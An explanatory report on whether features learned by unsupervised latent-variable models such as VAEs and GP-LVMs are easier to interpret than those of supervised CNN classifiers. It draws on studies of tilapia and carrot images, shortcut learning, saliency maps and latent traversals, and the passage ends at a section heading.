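# Are the features of unsupervised latent-variable models easier to interpret than those of supervised convolutional classifiers? The evidence from image data

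## What is being compared, and what makes a feature interpretable?

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of several fixed categories, such as species of plant or types of tissue. For most of the time since 2012, the usual tool has been the convolutional neural network (CNN), a stack of image filters learned from labelled examples. CNNs classify accurately, but a biologist who wants to know what distinguishes two populations of fish also needs to know which properties of the picture led to the labels, and whether those properties belong to the fish at all.

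Some researchers therefore begin without labels. They fit a model that compresses each image to a short list of numbers, work out what each number stands for, discard those that track something irrelevant, and train a classifier on the rest. Wöber, Curto and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying geographically differentiated features of Ethopian Nile tilapia (Oreochromis niloticus) morphology*, did this with photographs of fish from six lakes, and Wöber, Mehnen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Explanatory Factors of Machine Learning Models for Plant Classification*, with pictures of carrot and beet plants. In this report, a feature is any quantity that a model computes from an image. Both teams concluded that features learned without labels are easier to interpret than those of a CNN.

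A photograph in the plant study might show the feathery leaf of a young carrot in a field near Vienna, cropped to a square with soil around the leaf and the tip of a weed at the edge. The classifier has to label it "carrot" or "background" (soil, stones, other plants). Wöber and colleagues first computed 2G − R − B from the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which makes green parts bright and soil dark. They gave the CNN the resulting images at 64 × 64 resolution, so each image is a grid of 4,096 brightness values.

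### The supervised classifier

The first layer of a CNN holds a set of small filters, often 3 × 3 grids of weights. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the leaf picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and moves on to the next patch. The sums form a map with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter, for example along edges that slope to the right. A simple function then sets the negative values to zero. The second layer applies its own filters to the maps from the first, so its features respond to arrangements of edges. Higher layers respond to larger and more complicated arrangements, and the network shrinks the maps along the way so that each later feature covers more of the picture.

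The last layer turns the final features into one score $s_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Both Wöber studies used VGG16, a standard CNN, pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. They added a layer of 1,024 units and a softmax output with two classes for the plants and six for the fish, one per lake.

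Training then adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, here the cross-entropy. For one image, the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. If the network gives the leaf picture a carrot probability of 0.80, the loss is about 0.22; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. Each training step computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is repeated over many small batches of labelled images.

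Only the probability of the correct class enters this loss, so features matter only through their effect on that probability. Training strengthens filters that respond to the lobes of the carrot leaf if the lobes raise it, and will also strengthen filters for the soil around carrots if the soil's texture raises it just as well. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out more generally that supervised training usually just minimises error, which a model can do by learning correlations alone. Etheredge, Schartl and Jordan (2020), in *Decontextualized Learning for Interpretable Hierarchical Representations of Visual Patterns*, wrote that CNNs have seen limited use in basic biological research for the same reason, because they learn every correlation in the sample.

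Training a classifier puts little pressure on its features to be meaningful, even when every feature concerns the leaf. The last layer computes the scores as weighted sums of the features, $s = Wh$, where $h$ is the list of feature values and $W$ is the table of weights. If we mix the features with any invertible matrix $A$ and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, the scores do not change, because $(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$. A classifier with one feature for leaf width and one for leaf jaggedness therefore has exactly the same loss as one whose two features are both mixtures of width and jaggedness, although the architecture may restrict which mixtures a real network can reach. A CNN may still end up with meaningful features, and the shape of the leaf will often be the best cue available, but a low loss is not evidence that the features are meaningful.

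### Models that rebuild the picture

A CNN classifier is a discriminative model that maps pixels directly to a label. A generative model instead describes how the pixels are produced. In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) observed that modelling in the sciences is almost always generative, and that such models are usually intuitive because scientists can write known laws into them. They also conceded that when data are plentiful and the generative model is wrong in some respect, as nearly all are, a purely discriminative model will typically make fewer classification errors. Their remark about intuitiveness applies only partly to the models below, which turn causes into pixels through a flexible function learned from data, with no biology built in.

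Unsupervised latent-variable models explain each picture by a few latent variables, which are part of the model but not the dataset. Each variable is called a latent dimension, and the values of all the variables for one picture are called its code.

The autoencoder is the simplest way to get a code. An encoder network compresses the leaf picture to, say, 20 numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from those numbers alone. Training uses no labels and reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, for instance the squared difference averaged over all pixels. Since 20 numbers cannot store 4,096 arbitrary brightness values, the code has to capture regularities that many pictures share, such as where the leaf lies, how far it spreads, and how bright the ground is.

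Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, turned this into a probability model, the variational autoencoder (VAE). In this model, the leaf picture $x$ arises in two steps. First, a code $z$ comes from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Then the decoder $p_\theta(x|z)$, with weights $\theta$, produces a picture from that code. The ideal weights would make the real photographs as probable as possible. But the probability of one photograph is an integral over all possible codes, $p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, which is impractical to compute when the decoder is a neural network.

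The encoder gets around this. For each picture it outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent dimension $j$, which together define a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over the codes that could plausibly have produced the picture ($\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights). Training maximises a quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

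$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term. The computer draws a code from the encoder's distribution, decodes it and calculates how probable the original picture is under the result. With a Gaussian decoder this is, apart from constants, the squared distance between the picture and its reconstruction, as *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains. The variance assumed for the pixels determines how heavily that distance weighs against the other term.

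The subtracted term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It keeps the encoder's distribution near the prior. For Gaussians it has an exact formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

A dimension with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every photograph adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information. A dimension that places the leaf picture precisely, at $\mu_j = 2$ with $\sigma_j = 0.1$, adds about 3.8. Training therefore tends to keep a dimension in use only where it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the KL term, which is one reason to hope for a short and orderly code. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics work that derives the same bound, points out that without the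 KL term the VAE reduces to a standard autoencoder.

The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the photograph. So raising the bound makes the decoder a better model of the photographs and the encoder better at inferring which code belongs to which photograph.

The two Wöber studies relied mainly on a different model, the Bayesian Gaussian process latent variable model (GP-LVM). It also has latent values and a mapping from them to pixels, but the mapping is a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel fixes how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other, and the model has one such process for every pixel:

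$$f_i(z) \sim \mathcal{GP}\left(0,\, k(z,z')\right), \qquad k(z,z') = s^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j\,(z_j - z_j')^2\right)$$

Here $f_i$ gives the noise-free brightness of pixel $i$, $s^2$ sets the overall size of the variation, and $z$ and $z'$ are the codes of two photographs. For the leaf picture at 64 × 64, there are 4,096 processes, one per pixel, which share a kernel and take the same code as input. Two photographs with nearly equal codes should therefore have similar brightness at every pixel.

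The weight $w_j$ is the relevance of latent dimension $j$. If it is close to zero, moving along that dimension has almost no effect on the pixels. The model learns these weights from the images, so a researcher can sort the dimensions by relevance. Earlier versions of the GP-LVM estimated a single value for each latent number and tended to overfit, and adding dimensions typically improved their score even when the data did not need them. Damianou, Titsias and Lawrence (2014), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models*, gave each latent number a Gaussian distribution instead and maximised a lower bound with the same structure as the ELBO, a data-fit term minus a KL divergence from the prior. With this change, the weights of unneeded dimensions can shrink towards zero.

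In its standard form, this model has no encoder. The mean and variance of every latent value are free parameters, two per dimension per image, so 700 photographs and 150 dimensions would need 210,000 such parameters. Finding the code for a new photograph requires a new search, whereas a VAE encoder computes the code in a single pass.

"Relevance" is a misleading word for a biologist, because it measures how strongly the pixels vary along a dimension, and pixels of soil count as much as pixels of leaf. The squared error of an autoencoder also treats soil and leaf pixels alike. Wöber and colleagues noted in the fish study that the GP-LVM will pick up image features whether or not they matter biologically. The case for learning without labels therefore has to rest on what happens after the model has produced its code.

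### From code to class

The researcher first fits a GP-LVM or an autoencoder to the images without their labels, then examines the latent dimensions, usually by varying one while holding the others at their average and looking at which pixels change. Suppose that for the carrot pictures one dimension spreads and folds the leaf, another shifts it sideways, and a third brightens the soil. The researcher would discard the soil dimension. A conventional classifier then learns the labels from the remaining dimensions, without ever receiving the pixels.

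Researchers can select dimensions by different rules. In the fish study, Wöber and colleagues inspected the dimensions and excluded those that responded to the background of the photograph. In the plant study, they automated this step by dropping the GP-LVM dimensions of low relevance and then using a rank correlation test to find the ones related to the label. Correlation with the label shows that a dimension helps to predict the class, and a dimension that responds to soil could easily pass that test, but a person who sees the soil can reject the dimension however well it predicts.

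A CNN learns its features and its decision together in one training run, so researchers can examine the features only after the classifier has been trained.

Self-supervised networks and plain autoencoders resemble latent-variable models but should be distinguished from them. A self-supervised network also learns without human labels, on a task made from the images themselves, such as filling in hidden patches of the leaf picture or giving similar outputs for two different crops of the same photograph. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, distinguish generative models, which map a code to an image, from embeddings, which map an image to a list of numbers; autoencoders do both. Self-supervised networks mostly produce embeddings, typically with hundreds of features. These features have no prior distribution,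 so the networks are not latent-variable models in the strict sense. Even a network with a decoder normally uses it to fill gaps with the help of the visible patches, not to build the whole picture from a short code, so one cannot simply turn up a single feature and look at the resulting photograph. A plain autoencoder also lacks a prior, but its decoder makes that experiment possible, so it belongs with the VAE and the GP-LVM here.

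A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the internal activations of a trained network, not on pixels. It expresses each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that these features are easier to understand than the network's own units.

### Five meanings of "interpretable"

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. This definition doesn't specify what the person should then be able to do. Lipton had argued a year earlier that the word covers several distinct ideas, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes it as an ill-defined concept that many treat as a single property. For image features, the word can refer to at least five different abilities a person might gain.

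A person may be able to *name* the feature. They look at photographs in which its value is high and others in which it is low, and describe the difference with a phrase such as "how finely the leaf is divided".

A person may be able to point to a feature in a new picture without being able to name it, or the reverse. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment that measures the two abilities separately. Participants study a feature through example images and heatmaps, then either click where they expect it to respond in an unfamiliar image or describe in their own words what it represents. Someone might reliably click on a certain notch in a carrot leaf without having a word for it, while "the whole scene is bright" is easy to put into words but has no specific location to click.

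A feature may be interpretable in the sense that a person can *predict what changing it does*. Ross and colleagues test this by giving participants a slider for each latent dimension and asking them to turn one generated picture into another. People who understand the dimensions should do this faster and with fewer wrong moves. Latent-variable models start with an advantage in this sense of interpretability, because an autoencoder or GP-LVM can generate the changed picture directly, whereas a CNN classifier needs an additional method to do so.

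For biologists, the most important meaning of "interpretable" is that a specialist can *relate the feature to domain knowledge*. The way a carrot leaf divides is a botanical character, unlike the brightness of the soil under it. A clearer example is the pin that held some of the specimens in place in the fish photographs. Anyone can name the pin, point to it and say how the picture would look without it, but a specialist can't learn anything about tilapia anatomy from it. A feature can therefore pass the first three tests and fail this one. The reverse also happens, since a real anatomical difference may be too subtle for a layperson to describe.

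Finally, a person may be able to *list every feature before the model makes any decision*. Wöber and colleagues stress this advantage in the plant study, where they could display all the features that went into the classifier but had to examine the CNN one prediction at a time. Such a list is practical for a code of a dozen or so dimensions. The 1,024 units just before the CNN's output could also be listed, but a botanist would be unlikely to read through them all. Completeness is a weak property, though, because a full list may consist of twelve blurry patterns that nobody can name. A short code provides this kind of interpretability almost by construction, while the other four kinds require evidence about particular features and particular people.

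### Understanding a feature and understanding a decision

All five abilities concern features. Explaining a single decision, such as why the classifier called the leaf picture a carrot, is a separate matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a related distinction between global interpretability, which is knowing what patterns are present in general, and local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for a specific decision. They suggest that scientific understanding requires the global kind, while justifying a single decision requires the local kind.

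A model can have interpretable features without making interpretable decisions, and vice versa. Suppose a botanist has named every dimension that enters the second stage of the plant pipeline. The classifier there is a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, and the names don't reveal how it combines the dimensions. The botanist knows that the leaf picture scores high on spread and low on folding, but not whether it would still be classified as a carrot with slightly less spread. A simpler classifier helps only to a limited extent. Lipton points out that even the weights of a linear model can be fragile. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity. Similarly, dropping a soil dimension from the code could reverse the apparent role of a leaf dimension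 correlated with it.

A saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered for one output, may show that the CNN relied on the left half of the carrot leaf. It does not show whether the shape, brightness or texture of that half mattered, or what the network would use in another photograph. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard for both kinds of model. The features behind a decision must be understandable, or someone must translate them back into understandable properties of the input, and the model must also make explicit how it combines them. By that standard, naming every dimension of a code is not enough to make the classifier built on it interpretable.

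## Why might a CNN classifier rely on features that mean nothing to a biologist?

The argument against CNN features starts from the fact that training rewards any cue that predicts the label, soil as much as leaf. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this point an exact form. They consider two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale every feature $f$ to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label across the data:

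$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

When the loss of a simple linear classifier is written in terms of features, the only property of a feature that affects it is how well the feature predicts the label. A feature people recognize, such as ears or a tail, therefore has no advantage over an equally predictive one they don't recognize.

Photographs can contain many features that are useful for classification but are not anatomical. A field team may well photograph all the specimens from one site on the same day, in the same light and on the same surface. A classifier can then use the light and surface to predict the site. Ordinary testing does not expose this, because researchers usually test on a random share of the same photographs, where the light and surface also predict the site.

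Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test data like the training set but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They demonstrated one with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network easily learned to classify new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched the category. Rules based on shape or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have done just as well on the first test, so the score on that test did not show which rule the network had learned.

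Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network's design prevents it from taking this particular shortcut, but that depends on its last layers. Averaging the final feature maps over all positions discards location. The VGG16 that Wöber and colleagues trained on fish instead flattens those maps into a dense layer, which can weight the top left differently from the bottom right.

This shows only that a CNN can use cues without biological meaning. Experiments are needed to show whether a given CNN does, and "without biological meaning" can refer to three different things. The network may use artefacts outside the object, such as a pin. It may use patterns within the object that people cannot perceive. Or its individual units may each respond to several unrelated things, so that nobody can name them. This third problem is separate from the first, because a network whose units cannot be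 named may still rely entirely on anatomy, and a unit that detects the pin may be easy to name.

### Artefacts outside the object

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions and do sums, but he was actually reading the faces of the people who asked and could not answer without seeing them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two image classifiers. One was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises local image statistics without a deep network, and the other was a pretrained deep CNN. Both recognised horses very accurately in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs.

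Saliency maps for the Fisher vector model highlighted the lower left corner of some horse pictures, which contained a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the model's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

This well-known example is not evidence against CNNs, because the CNN's map for the same kind of picture marked the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the tag disappeared. But the CNN did rely on another artefact, which came from the preparation of the images rather than from the photographers. The CNN accepted only square inputs, so the researchers had to pad the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this border as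 a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed strongly when the padding method changed.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. The fish photographs are even more prone to this problem because the label is itself a place, so anything peculiar to the photography at one lake will predict it. In some of them, saliency maps marked the pin, dirt or the background.

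It is well established that CNNs can rely on artefacts outside the object, and later work has found more cases. The 2024 survey reports Clever Hans behaviour in anomaly detection as well as classification, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts. It is much less clear how often CNNs do this, because it depends on the photographs. In the horse pictures, for example, the CNN used the animal, while the simpler model used the tag.

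### Texture and shape

A classifier that relies on texture is using a visible property of the object, not an artefact or a pattern people can't see. Its features may still be of little use to a biologist who wants to study body form.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these images to people and CNNs and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Shape accounted for 95.9% of these answers from people, 22.1% from the CNN ResNet-50, and 17.2% from VGG-16, the network used in both Wöber studies. They then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with each photograph redone in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and its share of shape answers rose to 81%.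 The preference for texture therefore came more from the training images than from the architecture.

This result shaped the discussion for years, but recent work disputes it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so texture took up more of the image than shape did. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised the shape score of ordinary networks by as much as training on stylised pictures did.

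Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 20 human participants and 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

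| Cue suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98 | 80 | 87 |
| Overall shape | 97 | 83 | 94 |
| Local shape | 76 | 28 | 62 |
| Colour | 100 | 92 | 95 |

On these figures, the basic CNN depends mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts. The comparison between cues is inexact because the filter leaves some texture behind and the shuffled pieces have artificial edges that could themselves confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

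Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another weakness in the original test. When CNNs could choose among all the ImageNet labels, they named the correct shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures and the correct texture in 21%. A ratio of two such small numbers is weak evidence of how a network handles clear pictures. Kim and colleagues built separate sets of shape pictures and texture pictures that people could recognise reliably. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these pictures, against 0.77 on the old test. They selected categories with a distinctive shape or a distinctive texture, so the result shows that the network can use both, but not which it would rely on more in an ordinary photograph that contains both.

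We can therefore no longer safely assume that CNNs have a general texture bias, and we can infer little about fish from the 17.2% for VGG-16. The features a network relies on also depend on the images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and satellite pictures, and found that the medical classifiers depended more on colour and the satellite classifiers more on texture than classifiers of everyday photographs. Finding out what a network uses in tilapia would require measuring it on tilapia images. Even if the network were shown to rely on texture, its features could still be meaningful, since skin markings can differ between populations just as body depth can.

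### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is a picture with a change so small that people do not notice it, although a classifier gives a different answer. Researchers had often treated such errors as quirks of the network. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of them come from real regularities in the photographs. They call a useful feature robust if it still correlates with the label after an opponent has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

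$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, all too small for a person to notice. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. It predicts the label in ordinary photographs, but an invisible change can reverse its prediction.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) shows that a network can classify pictures using features that mean nothing to a person. The experiment used the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, the researchers picked a random target class, changed the pixels very slightly until a standard classifier assigned the picture to that class, and then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels would look wrong to a person, who might see a dog labelled "cat".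 A new network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the normal set and about 10% for guessing.

A stricter version of the experiment shows that visible information leaking into the changed pictures cannot explain the result. Each class was given one fixed wrong class as its target instead of a random one, so anything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer in the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The network must have learned from the invisible changes, and these must contain patterns that also predict the class in untouched photographs.

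Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. They also confirmed an earlier finding that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with predictive features. To produce such examples, they searched for changes that fooled one network but not a group of networks with the same design and different starting weights. Training on the resulting pictures gave 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. When the attack could change each pixel by only 1/255 of the brightness range, about 64% of the successful examples had almost no effect on the other networks. At 8/255, this fell to 0.2%. These results support a narrower version of the claim by Ilyas and colleagues. CNNs do learn predictive patterns that people cannot perceive, but a network's error on an adversarial example does not prove that it used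 such a pattern.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans, whereas robust ones have clear edges and sensible combinations of colours. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a partly different account, in which some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look like nothing by themselves but occur together with recognisable parts of the object, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers whether the limitation might be human, since our eyes have limited acuity and we may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole picture.

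A pattern in photographs of fish scales that is too faint for the eye could be a real difference between two populations or noise from one camera's sensor. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cannot distinguish these cases, because they measure whether a pattern predicts the label, not where it comes from. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people cannot perceive these patterns, but not the stronger claim that the patterns have no biological meaning.

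### Units with mixed responses

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) examined single units of the image classifier InceptionV1. Many responded to something recognisable, such as curves or dogs' heads, but one responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such mixed units polysemantic. They may arise because a network needs more features than it has units and therefore spreads each feature over several units. As explained earlier, the loss does not prevent this mixing.

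A mixed unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is hard to name, but both are ordinary, visible things. Mixed units are therefore not evidence that a network relies on artefacts or invisible patterns. They do make a network harder to interpret unit by unit, and sparse autoencoders are one attempt to solve that problem. The evidence against the CNNs in the fish and plant studies comes from saliency maps for whole predictions, which do not show individual units.

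### How the two kinds of saliency map work

Both studies used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues. LRP starts with the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Suppose that unit $j$ has received the relevance $R_j$. It hands this on to the units $i$ in the layer below in proportion to $z_{ij}$, the contribution of each to its activation:

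$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If unit $j$ has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The outer sum adds up what unit $i$ receives from all the units above it. Each step only redistributes what is already there, so the relevances of all pixels $p$ should add up to the original score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

This property fixes the total score but not how it is distributed across pixels, so a method that gave the entire score to one corner pixel would also satisfy it. The map therefore depends on the propagation rule, and LRP has several, which treat negative contributions and very small denominators differently.

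Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not go back to the pixels. It usually stops at the last convolutional layer, where each filter $k$ has produced a map with the value $A^k_{uv}$ at position $(u,v)$. The method first computes how strongly the score $s_c$ of class $c$ would respond to a small increase at each position of this map, and averages the results over all $N$ positions. This gives the filter a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the filter maps with these weights and sets negative sums to zero:

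$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\right)$$

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges $M$ to the size of the photograph. In VGG16, an image of 224 × 224 pixels has shrunk to 14 × 14 positions by the last convolutional layer, so neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the original image. This explains why Wöber and colleagues found the Grad-CAM maps of the fish much coarser than the LRP maps, although both kinds of map marked areas off the fish. A map this coarse can hardly separate a thin pin from the skin around it.

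### What a map leaves open

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned, so it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by randomising the weights from the output layer down. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those of guided backpropagation, another popular method, stayed almost the same until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. These maps mostly resembled the output of an edge detector. A person would still have found them convincing, because they highlighted the edges of objects, which people expect a sensible network to use.

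*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) extended the criticism to LRP. Some LRP rules pass on only positive contributions. Applying them over many layers multiplies matrices without negative entries, and the product tends towards a matrix that yields nearly the same pattern whatever relevance values come back from later layers. The map then barely depends on those layers or on the class it is supposed to explain.

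In their 2023 reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder and colleagues argued that a faithful map should change only to some extent when the test randomises the upper layers. The lower layers still produce the same activations, and strong activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score very well on the test. Their reply weakens the case for ranking methods by randomisation, but it doesn't make every LRP map trustworthy. A reader needs to know which rule produced a map and, preferably, whether the map changes when computed for a different class.

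People can also miss things in good maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through the CNN's maps for all 20 PASCAL categories without noticing the aeroplane padding. They found it only with spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks a class's maps to a common size and groups similar ones together. For the Fisher vector model, the horse maps fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the source tag in upright pictures, and the source tag in wide pictures. A few typical maps chosen by hand could easily have all come from the first group.

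Even a correct map does not show which property of the marked pixels mattered. A filter that detects a fish's outline responds to the contrast between the fish and its background, so it takes in pixels from both sides of the edge. If a network uses body shape, the map should therefore mark a narrow band of background around the body. A marked patch of dirt far from the fish is much harder to explain this way. If a network instead relies on a faint pattern in the skin that people cannot see, the map will mark the skin, and a biologist will probably think the network uses anatomy. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as models use non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

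If a map marks the pin in a fish photograph, then under the rules of the method the pin's pixels contributed to the score, even though the pin has no biological meaning. The network might still have given the same answer without the pin, because the fish may have been sufficient. Lapuschkin and colleagues could say more about the source tag because they had removed it and pasted it elsewhere. One map also cannot show how much of the overall accuracy comes from pins. In the fish study, the pin influenced the prediction for a specimen from Lake Tana but not for one from Lake Ziway. Measuring the pins' effect on accuracy would require covering them in all the photographs and testing the network again.

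A mark on the fish itself supports an even weaker conclusion, because the network may have used the height of the back at that point, the pattern of the scales or something no person can see. A biologist can find out which it used only by changing one of these properties in the photograph and leaving the others alone.

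## How do researchers work out what a latent dimension stands for?

A latent-variable model describes each image with a list of unnamed numbers. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, a review of methods for measuring cells in microscope images, calls such features "anonymous latent variables". Older measurement software labels each quantity with the part of the cell, the image channel and the property it describes. A researcher who wants to drop the soil dimensions from a code and keep the leaf dimensions has to work out what each dimension represents, and the approach depends on getting this right.

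### Changing one dimension and looking

The most common method is the latent traversal, which needs a trained decoder and the code of one image. The researcher changes one entry of the code in small steps, keeps the others fixed and decodes the code at each step, which gives a strip of pictures. If the carrot leaf becomes more spread out along the strip and nothing else changes, "spread" is a reasonable name for the dimension.

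In *Training instance segmentation neural network with synthetic datasets for crop seed phenotyping*, Toda, Okura and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE on pictures of 4,464 single barley seeds from 19 cultivars. The VAE had only two latent dimensions, Z1 and Z2, so one grid of decoded seeds could show the effect of both. From the grid they concluded that Z1 tended to involve the seed's colour (that is, its brightness) and size, and Z2 its length. These labels are not very satisfactory, because Z1 covers two properties and length is itself a part of size. A researcher who dropped Z1 to remove brightness would also lose information about size.

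The decoder can also make a traversal misleading. Suppose that half the fish with a certain code have a dark spot at some pixel (brightness 0) and the other half have light skin there (brightness 1). A decoder trained on squared error minimizes its error by outputting 0.5, a grey that none of the fish have. Fine detail therefore blurs when the code doesn't specify where it is. If fish at one end of a dimension have more spots, but in unpredictable positions, the traversal will show the skin getting slightly darker rather than more spotted.

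The weight of the KL term affects how much a traversal can reveal. A β-VAE multiplies that term by a number β, usually above 1, to try to make the code more orderly. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, found that lower values of β reconstruct the original images better. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, compared several VAEs on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. Their β-VAE had a reconstruction error of 19.6, compared with 10.2 for a standard VAE. It never had more than one informative dimension, while the standard VAE had up to ten, so there was hardly anything in its code to traverse.

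Traversals can also produce unrealistic combinations of values. In real images the dimensions often vary together, but a traversal changes one and holds the rest fixed, so it can reach codes unlike any the decoder processed in training, and the resulting pictures are extrapolations. Fil and colleagues explain that the codes of a plain autoencoder, or of a VAE with a low β, cluster tightly around the training images, and that a code picked at random is unlikely to decode to anything meaningful. A stronger KL term makes the model use more of the space. Traversals of a plain autoencoder, such as the one in the plant study, therefore need more caution than those of a VAE. The average code can also be a bad starting point. If carrot pictures and soil pictures form two separate clusters, the average lies between them and may decode to a picture that is neither.

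### Mapping where the pixels change

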